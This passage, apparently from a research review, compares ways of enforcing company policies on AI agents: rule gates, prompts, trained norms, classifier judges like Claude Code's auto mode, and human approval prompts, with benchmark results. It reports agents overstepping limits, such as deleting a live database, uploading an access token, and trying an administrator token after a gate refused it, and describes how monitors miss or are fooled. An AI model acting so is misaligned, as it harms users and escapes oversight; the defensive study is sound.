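| Escalate | high risk score, untrusted device, unexpected location, a possible sanctions match, or a new payee and an amount of at least 1,000 |
| Deny | identity check not passed, sanctions match, suspected money-mule account, or signs of tampering |

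Even these rules need an order of precedence. A payment of 500 to a known payee can meet every condition of the first rule while the account is suspected of being a money mule, so one rule allows the payment and another denies it. A payment of 500 to a new payee may match none of the three rules. Mavračić presents them as a selection, so the full card may cover this case, but a bank should check, because a valid file can still have gaps and contradictions.

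Cards can also contain exceptions. Each exception records who approved it, why, and how long it is valid. For the flooded factory that needs a pump from an unlisted supplier, the head of purchasing could approve a 12-hour exception to the supplier rule, and the gate would let the order through. In Mavračić's medical example, a remote clinic can get a 12-hour exception only if two people approve it. The duration must be written as a number followed by a unit, such as "12h", but "99y" would also pass. The company therefore has to set its own maximum to keep temporary exceptions from becoming permanent.

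Mavračić suggests that the agent itself could read and apply the card. But a model may not follow the card, just as it may not follow any other instruction, so a company that wants enforcement should have a gate read it instead. The examples show that the format can hold rules from banking and medicine, but they do not measure how a card changes an agent's behaviour.

### What a gate does to violations and to the work

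Yu and colleagues did measure this for NOMOS by running the airline and online-shop tasks of τ²-bench with and without the gate. Gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), acted as both the agent and the customers. The agent attempted each airline task five times and each shop task four times. The researchers used a separate set of hand-written rules to count violations among the calls that change records.

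| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Runs that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that completed it without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

These are large reductions, though their size depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation clause. If a customer's single "yes" may cover several announced changes, the gate lowers the rate from only 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from only 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop, and the shop's gain in violation-free runs almost disappears. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

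The gate did not make the agent less successful overall. The small drop in completed shop tasks and the airline's gain on single attempts could both be due to chance. But the estimated probability of completing an airline task three times in a row rose from 23% to 37%, which is statistically significant. Yu and colleagues explain that a forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's records in the wrong state, so the benchmark counts the task as failed. If the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still complete the task correctly.

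However, an agent can complete many of the airline tasks without changing any records. Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama-3.3-70B, another open-weight model. With the gate, it made only 28 state-changing calls in 250 runs but completed the task in 117 of them (46.8%), compared with 22.8% without the gate. At least 89 of the successful runs therefore changed no records. Since each task had five runs, changing nothing must be a correct outcome for at least 18 of the 50 tasks. A real airline whose customers mostly have valid requests would probably benefit less from the gate.

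The AgentDojo results show how much useful work a gate can block. Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page security policy for each of the benchmark's four settings, compiled it, and ran Gemma with and without attacks:

| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
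| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but the gate made the Slack agent nearly useless. Its main rule allows the agent to write only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named. This rarely blocks a payment. But a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to find the link by reading messages. An attacker's link would arrive in the same way, and the rule does not distinguish between the two. A company can estimate in advance how often the rule would interfere by counting how many of its agent's tasks involve addresses or files that the user does not name.

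A gate can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, and the size of the drop depends partly on how the gate refuses calls. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate and 68.9% when refusals stated only that the call had not been executed. They completed 70.9% when refusals also included the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Task success was higher with these explanations than with bare refusals for four of the five models, but lower for the largest.

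### Results with stronger agents

He and colleagues tested four commercial models on the same airline and shop tasks, including Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from early 2026. Without a gate, Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of the airline runs, compared with 36% to 42% for the other three models. In the shop it had no such advantage: it broke a rule in 12.3% of runs, and the others did so in 9.6% to 14%. He and colleagues compared Soteria with no gate and with two earlier rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. These are the results for Opus 4.6:

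| | Airline: runs without a violation | Airline: completed without a violation | Shop: runs without a violation | Shop: completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 82.0% | 52.0% | 87.7% | 46.5% |
| AgentSpec | 86.0% | 56.0% | 88.6% | 37.7% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 84.0% | 50.0% | 88.6% | 29.8% |
| Soteria | 100.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% | 90.4% |

Soteria's perfect record follows from its design, because the formulas that define a violation in this test are the same ones its monitor enforces. He and colleagues also corrected some of these formulas while auditing the results. The record therefore shows that the monitor works as intended, but not that the formulas capture the whole policy. Task completion rates are more informative, because completion also depends on the benchmark's own scoring. In the shop, Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with either of the earlier monitors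 than with no gate.

Soteria's advantage probably comes from combining a monitor with a plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can check its plan for what to do instead. He et al. added the parts one at a time for two smaller models on the airline tasks. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini completed 50% of tasks without a violation and Gemini 3 Flash completed 38%. Adding the monitor raised these figures to 60% and 62%. They did not run this comparison for Opus 4.6.

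The plans raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to about $0.80. They also did not help on every benchmark. On a third one, with long tasks involving files and documents, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without a gate and 18.6% with Soteria, although only 11.6% of the runs without a gate were both complete and free of violations.

### Violations that a gate cannot see

All these gates had access to the facts their rules needed. In a company, those facts may be in a system that the gate does not check. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The human resources department has temporarily stored a file called "Team Reference Sheet" in the folder. The file includes guidance on pay, and only human resources staff and managers may see it. The assistant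 cannot tell this from the file's name or the folder listing, so it shares the file. A gate with a rule against sharing restricted files would also let it through unless it had data showing that this file was restricted.

Wu and Gong built a benchmark of 60 tasks with such a hidden violation and 60 similar but harmless ones, set in a simulated company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. The violations fall into eight types, such as writing to a lawyer whose engagement has ended, or sending an outside partner a summary that draws on a confidential report the agent read earlier. The agent's tools return ordinary business data without confidentiality or status labels. Wu and Gong tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had people review all 600 runs.

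The models committed a violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky tasks. A conscientious new employee with the same information might have shared the folder too, so this does not show that the models were careless. The prompt also told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably led to more violations. When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the prompt, but still no labels, the overall share of risky tasks with a violation fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. The effect varied widely by model. With the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed a violation in 25% of risky tasks and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

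Wu and Gong then compared two automatic checks on the recorded runs. The first looked for suspicious content such as sums of money or the word "salary". It caught 40% of the violations and rarely raised a false alarm. The second, called Sentinel, had access to the hidden labels. It stores the company's people and documents as a network and tests each proposed action on a temporary copy. If the agent tries to email a partner after reading an internal report, Sentinel adds a link from the report to the partner and checks whether the rules allow it. Sentinel blocked 88% of the violations, with five false alarms in 599 runs.

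This is an optimistic figure. Wu and Gong designed both Sentinel and the benchmark, and gave Sentinel complete and correct records. To find out what happens with worse records, they randomly removed people and documents from the network. This was a separate simulation, in which Sentinel caught every violation as long as the network was complete:

| Share of people and documents in the network | Average share of violations caught |
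|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

Some gaps matter much more than others. Removing the outside contact with the most connections lowered the share caught by 23.3 percentage points, while 8 of the 26 most important entries made no difference when removed individually. Without the labels that show whether a person or document is internal or external, Sentinel caught only 40%. A company with incomplete records should start with these labels and its most frequent outside contacts. Until the records are complete, the gate could refuse whenever a label is missing, as LeanGuard does with missing evidence. But if the company has labelled only half its documents, its agents could not share the other half.

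## Instructions, model training and classifier judges

A gate can apply a rule only after someone has reduced it to facts that software can look up, but a language model can work from the rule's text. It can account for an exception that appears a few lines after a ban on changing basic-economy tickets, which the compiled airline rule left out. It can also apply words such as "reasonable", which don't correspond to a fact that software can look up. A company can put its policy in the agent's instructions, choose a model whose developer trained it on written norms, or have a second model judge the first one's proposed actions. In each case, compliance depends on a model's interpretation of the norm, which may be wrong.

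### Policy text in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the policy into the system prompt, the text that the deploying company places before every conversation. An employee can change the prompt in minutes, and it covers what the agent writes as well as its tool calls. It can also tell a purchasing agent, "Ask the head of purchasing before you commit us to anything unusual," which a programmer could not turn into a condition without first deciding what counts as unusual.

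But the model bases its next action on the customer's messages and the contents of files as well as the prompt. How much the prompt helps varies widely. Claude Sonnet 5 and the small Gemma model both broke policies that were in their prompts, and Gemma did so in most of its state-changing airline calls.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, to each of three coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Many requests did not specify whose jobs or files the agent could touch. They then repeated the tasks with an added sentence that named the permitted environment, owner and component. For example, the sentence could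 limit the agent to files in the development environment that belong to the user Alex and the login project.

| Agent | Tasks with forbidden changes, original request | With the added sentence | Correct final state, original request | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 128 | 0 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 of 128 | 0 | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 24 of 128 | 0 | 21% | 49% |

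None of the agents proposed a forbidden action in the 384 new runs. Qwen Code left many tasks unfinished because it kept trying and failing to write to a memory file.

The test conditions were more favourable than those in a company, where the policy runs to many pages and customers sometimes argue. The researchers derived each added sentence from the benchmark's answer key, so it was short, correct and complete, and nobody tried to mislead the agents. Zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 1%, which would matter to a company whose agents complete thousands of tasks a day. Still, the result suggests that a company should write down the missing rule before buying anything more elaborate.

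Coding agents can also read standing instructions from a rules file in the project. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared such files with a gate in four coding agents. With a neutral file and no gate, the agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. This left little room for a stricter file to improve the result, and the study reached no verdict. In one gated run, an agent tried to purge a calendar, and the gate refused seven times. The agent tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and reported this openly at the end, apparently seeing nothing wrong with it.

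### Norms in model training

Developers can also try to build norms into the model itself. They write a document describing how the model should behave, have people or another model compare its answers with the document, and train the model to produce matching answers more often. Such a document is sometimes called a constitution, after the one Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), it would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above finishing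 a task, so a model should fail the task rather than work around the rules.

A gate could enforce part of the duty to accept shutdown by blocking known ways to evade it, but it could not check whether people can understand a model's explanation, because that depends on both the explanation and the reader. Training can influence behaviour even in situations that nobody listed, because a model generalises from its examples. But developers can test only a limited number of situations, and they cannot yet inspect a model to confirm that it learned the norm they intended rather than one that fits the same training examples.

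Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft code meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft published the draft without having used it in training, so there is no trained model yet on which to measure how well the code works.

Researchers have measured how well models follow a narrower norm, that they should not obey instructions hidden in the text they read. Yu and colleagues cite Meta SecAlign, a set of open-weight models trained to resist such attacks. Attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 1.9% of the time against the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. That rate is low, but an attacker can send hundreds of messages, so a bank should not rely on the model alone to protect its customers' money.

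For broader norms, there is evidence of failures but no failure rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which Claude models deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but took steps the user had not approved. Microsoft's rule that a violation counts as a failure, even if the task succeeds, is aimed at this behaviour.

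A deploying company usually has no say in how the model is trained. It cannot have the developer train the model to apply its EUR 5,000 limit, and it would not want to wait for a new model each time the limit changed. Training shapes the model's general behavior, and the company has to add its own rules by other means.

### Writing the judge's prompt

One of those means is a classifier judge. Someone has to write its instructions, and a long policy document makes a poor prompt because most of it is irrelevant to any single action.

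Policy as Prompt automates this step. It arranges the requirements from a company's documents in a tree, links each entry to its source, and turns the tree into prompts for classifiers. As with the source field in a structured rule, a reviewer can follow the links back to the original sentence, and the company can see which prompts to update when that sentence changes. Another system, PolicyGuard, compiles a policy into a separate checklist for each tool, so a judge checking a refund would not have to read the rules about baggage.

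Neither method requires a programmer to define every term. "Offer compensation only if the customer has a genuine complaint" can go into a checklist as it stands. This saves work, but it postpones deciding what counts as genuine. The company can find out which complaints its judge classifies as genuine only by looking at the verdicts, and a verdict can be wrong even when the prompt is correct and perfectly linked to its source.

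### Auto mode for Claude Code

Claude Code has one of the best-documented judges in regular use. It originally asked the developer to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode in which a classifier makes these decisions, at first as a research preview. Anthropic later made this mode the default on several plans, citing a comparison with human review in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

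Not every action reaches the classifier. In the version that Anthropic describes, actions take one of these routes:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do commands that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all shell commands, because otherwise the classifier would never see the most dangerous actions.
2. Changes to files inside the project also run immediately, since the developer can review and undo them with version control.
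3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same information before it decides.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They do not receive what the agent wrote about its actions, because the agent might persuade the judge to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. They also do not receive the results of tool calls, because an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate check scans those results for attacks and warns the agent.

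If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a classifier that can't see the tool results can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

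Unlike a list of forbidden commands, a judge of this kind can interpret what an agent is doing. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script does, not just the harmless-looking command that starts it. It also has to decide what the user has authorised. Under its instructions, the question "can we fix this?" authorises nothing, and "clean up my branches" is too vague to authorise deleting a whole batch. The prompt contains more than twenty blocking rules by default, and a company can add its own trusted systems, forbidden actions and exceptions.

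When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the assignment as if it came from a user, so a classifier that watched only the second agent would consider everything in the assignment authorised. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

Anthropic published these error rates for the first release, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

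| | False blocks: 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Missed: 52 real overeager actions | Missed: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but misses dangerous actions more often. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 500 tool calls would be wrongly blocked about twice. A false block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After repeated blocks, auto mode passes the decision to the user.

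The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused one or someone had flagged it later, so the sample contains no overreach that went unnoticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no version that gained more than it lost.

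### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on the 128 tasks that Yang and colleagues later reused. In these tasks, the user's aim is clear, but the request does not specify exactly which objects the agent may change or how much damage is acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%.

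Part of the difference arises because the classifier does not check changes to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. For instance, when the expected command for deleting old files was unavailable, agents edited the file that recorded which ones existed. The miss rate for such clean-up tasks was 92.9%. Version control may let a developer undo an edit, but that does not help if nobody reviews it or if the edit has already affected another system.

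Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it still missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to a different workload and do not regard the two sets of results as contradictory. Anthropic measured dangerous actions from its employees' real work, while the benchmark consists entirely of requests designed to be ambiguous. Neither set of results predicts another company's error rates, which depend on how precisely its employees write their requests.

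In November 2026, Yang and colleagues found out what was behind many of these misses. They recorded the decisions of all three products' checkers on the original requests:

| Product | Forbidden actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the permitted actions than of the forbidden ones, and none of the three products distinguished between them to a statistically significant degree. However, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.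 A human colleague given the same request might have approved the deletion too.

The missing rules do not fully explain the errors made by the classifier in Claude Code. Its instructions treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised, so it should have blocked many of these actions even without a rule about ownership.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again:

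| Product | Missed violations, original request | With the rule | False blocks, original request | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell at once, which a stricter threshold could not have achieved. A more capable judge model did not have this effect. With the original requests, it missed 82 of 84 forbidden Codex actions, up from 77, and 26 of 35 forbidden Qwen Code actions, up from 25. For Claude Code, switching to Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 to 1, but only because that model refused every second-stage question and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

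Some errors remained even with explicit rules. In a common test procedure, nine models used as judges missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without the results of earlier tool calls, because a command such as "cancel job 4812" does not show whose job it is. With those results, they missed 4%. Anthropic withholds such results from its classifier to protect it from attacks, and Yang and colleagues did not test how much more vulnerable a judge becomes when it receives them. A company could avoid this dilemma by giving the judge only the job's owner and project, taken directly from the company's own database. But with that data and an explicit rule, a gate could decide these cases without a judge.

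Codex had a different problem. Its checker rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the added rules, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible. The checker's ratings reflected the rule, but its decisions treated the lack of authorisation as one consideration among several. A company that wants a firm prohibition should have software automatically block any action rated "not authorised".

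### What a judge costs compared with a gate

A gate always returns the same result for the same call and facts. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden Claude Code actions, with the original requests, to the classifier three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An auditor therefore cannot rely on repeating a classifier's check to find out why an order went through.

Judges are also slower. PolicyGuard's judge reads the whole conversation each time the agent proposes to change a record. Yu and colleagues built their own version of this judge to compare with their gate, NOMOS. In 250 simulated airline conversations, the judge made 347 decisions, each requiring a language model call, and the average conversation took 74% longer. NOMOS took microseconds per decision and made no model calls. Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own product, but it is unsurprising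 that the judge was slower. The delay may be tolerable in a customer chat, but the cost of model calls grows with every change the agents propose.

PolicyGuard's developers report that its quality falls when a different model is the judge. A company that uses a model as a judge should repeat its tests whenever it changes that model, even if the policy stays the same. If the company uses a gate instead, changing the agent's model may change what the agent proposes but not how the gate checks it.

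Progent, another system, combines the two. A language model writes rules based on each request, and ordinary software enforces them. Yu and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same Gemma model they had used to test NOMOS. With Progent, 5.6% of the attacks succeeded, whereas none did with NOMOS. Most of the successful attacks involved two requests, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". That request doesn't name an account, so the model had no basis for a rule about who may receive the money. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

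A company can also reserve the judge for cases that its fixed rules leave open. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes such a system for agents that run commands and access files. The system first rewrites disguised commands in plain form, since an attacker can hide a deletion command behind a variable name. It then applies 170 rules and gives each action one of four verdicts: allow, warn, review or block. If the verdict is "review", or in some cases "warn", an optional judge also considers the action, and the system keeps the more severe of the two verdicts.

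The judge can therefore make a decision stricter but never more lenient. It can block violations that would have passed with a warning, but it can also wrongly block harmless actions, and it cannot release harmless actions that the rules have stopped. It is not consulted on actions that the rules allow outright, so a dangerous command that matches no rule goes through. In Yang's tests, the production rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios and 96.7% of another 630, though Yang had already revised the rules in response to those 630. If the judge is unreachable, the verdict is "review", which requires a person or a second policy to decide.

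## Warnings and approval requests shown to people

When AgentTrust's verdict is "review", someone may get a message that describes the action and asks for a decision. Hospitals have shown doctors similar messages for decades, such as drug interaction warnings, and researchers have tested some in randomised trials. The evidence about AI agents is far newer, and much of it comes from one company.

### Four kinds of prompt

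Compliance prompts differ mainly in what a person must do before the work can continue:

| Prompt | What the person must do | Example for an employee who orders goods |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | nothing | a line beside the order form states the EUR 5,000 limit |
| Dismissible warning | close the message | a window reports that the order is above the limit, with an "OK" button |
| Warning that requires a reason | choose or type a justification | the employee enters "urgent repair" and the order goes out |
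| Approval request | wait for an authorised person to answer | the order stays on hold until the head of purchasing decides |

Medical researchers call a reminder a passive alert and divide other prompts into soft stops and hard stops, but they don't all define "hard stop" the same way. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses the term for an alert that blocks an order until the prescriber takes a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that needs a response before the prescriber can continue. Under the second definition, a box that accepts "ok" as a reason would count as a hard stop, even though it would stop very few prescribers.

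That study describes how hospitals and clinics turned a state law, the STOP Act, into prompts. Some prompts linked to the law, some asked prescribers to confirm with a yes or no that they were complying, and some warned them when a prescription exceeded the limit. Other hospitals and clinics prefilled the form with a supply of 3, 5 or 7 days, a default that doesn't interrupt anyone. A purchasing form could likewise open with an approved supplier selected.

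Medical evidence may make approval requests from AI agents look easier to answer well than they are. Hospital software warns doctors about their own actions, usually when they have just been thinking about the patient. A person asked to approve an action proposed by an agent may have been doing something else, and must first work out what the action is meant to achieve.

### Designing an approval request

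*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 59 research papers, 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, and 26 security plugins. It breaks the design of an approval request into six choices. Several of the options involve a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage an agent can do.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | one command or tool call; a batch of related actions; a plan; a change to a file; wider permissions for the agent |
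| How much one answer covers | one command; every use of a tool; a plan; a whole session |
| What triggers the request | every action; an attempt to leave the sandbox; high estimated risk; a known dangerous pattern; a rule the user wrote; the agent's low confidence |
| Which answers are possible | yes or no; yes or no, with the answer remembered; approve, edit or reject; approve with comments |
| What the person sees | only a question; the raw command; the command and its risk; the file before and after; a summary that opens into details |
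| How the system limits fatigue | remembered answers; free action inside the sandbox; screening by risk; approval of plans; permission for a session; no requests at all |

These choices affect each other. If the purchasing agent asks about every order above EUR 5,000, the manager sees separate purchases and may not notice that three of them furnish the same office. If it asks once for permission to furnish the third floor for up to EUR 20,000, the manager can judge the project as a whole. A gate can then check that the orders stay within that total, which also catches orders split into amounts below EUR 5,000.

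According to Wang and colleagues, the usual approval request shows one command as a single line of raw text. File comparisons and plan summaries are more informative, but fewer systems use the kinds of approval that include them.

Each way of limiting fatigue also weakens the protection or depends on some other safeguard. The most common is an "always allow" button, and every click on it adds to what the agent may do without asking. Few systems help users revoke these permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission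 prompts.

A sandbox reduces interruptions without relying on remembered answers. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But someone has to set the sandbox's boundary correctly. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let the agent write to live data during a development task.

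They prefer screening by risk, in which harmless actions run immediately and only risky ones reach a person. In controlled experiments, RTBAS, a research system of this kind, stopped all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. None of the 21 systems had adopted it.

### Do deployed systems still rely on people?

As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 systems asked people to approve actions while the agent was running. Sixteen let people configure the agent's scope, such as the folders, tools and websites it could reach, and 14 used written policies. No system let users label data sources as trusted or untrusted, and none used what Wang and colleagues call intent anchoring, in which software compares each action with the user's original request. They conclude that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

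The counts come from public documentation. One researcher classified most of the material, and another did spot checks. The counts reflect the features a product offers, not the ones its users leave on, so a system whose users have all clicked "always allow" still counts as having runtime approval.

Claude Code is one of the 21 systems. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier replaces most approval requests. The claim by Wang and colleagues still holds if it is read as a claim about whole products. Most of the user's own permission rules still apply before the classifier, and the user can switch to another mode. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

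However, that fallback brings in a person only when the classifier has blocked something, so nobody receives a request about an action it wrongly allows. A model alone now decides whether an action that reaches the classifier is safe, so the claim no longer holds at the level where it matters most. Auto mode also checks whether actions match what the user wants, which comes close to intent anchoring. Codex, another of the 21 systems, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

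Wang and colleagues' better argument for keeping people involved is that only the user knows some of the necessary information, such as the unstated rules in Yang and colleagues' test. But the user can supply this information before the agent starts instead of through approval requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that software look for unclear points in a task and ask about them then, when the user is already thinking about the job. One question about whose files the agent may delete could replace dozens of requests to approve individual deletions.

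### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic defends the change with data on how people used the old prompts. Users approved 97% of permission requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

People may well approve actions without reviewing them carefully, but the 97% approval rate alone doesn't establish this. If 97% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve the same share. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but it is weak evidence that reviewing plans catches dangerous actions, because a developer may reject a plan simply to get a neater design.

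Hospitals have the same difficulty with override rates. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so some of the overrides are correct. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a measurable definition of alert fatigue in only one of the 22 systematic reviews it examined.

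Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. This takes more work than counting clicks, because someone has to judge which responses were appropriate, but it also helps in choosing the right remedy. People who ignore all types of alert equally may be getting too many. If they ignore one serious type in particular, they may misunderstand the danger, and Ray and colleagues warn that reducing those alerts could then remove ones that matter.

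### One dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

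The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which they disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so in this setting a human check after the classifier would have added very little.

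Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's results did not change with session length. These figures are much closer to the measure that Ray and colleagues recommend than the 97% approval rate is, because refusal was always the appropriate response. But each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue can also explain only part of the problem, because even the early figure is low.

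The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. To match the classifier, developers would still have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as these testers did.

The choice of commands matters more, because all of them were clearly dangerous and a classifier needs to know little about the user to recognise such commands. Auto mode's classifier did far worse in the test by Ji and colleagues, where the requests did not state the limits. A developer who knows which jobs belong to a colleague might do better on such requests, but neither study compared the classifier with such a person. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands each side would have refused in its experiment.

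Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to prefer auto mode. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it sells models meant to run for hours uninterrupted. Its evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

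### A warning that stopped too much

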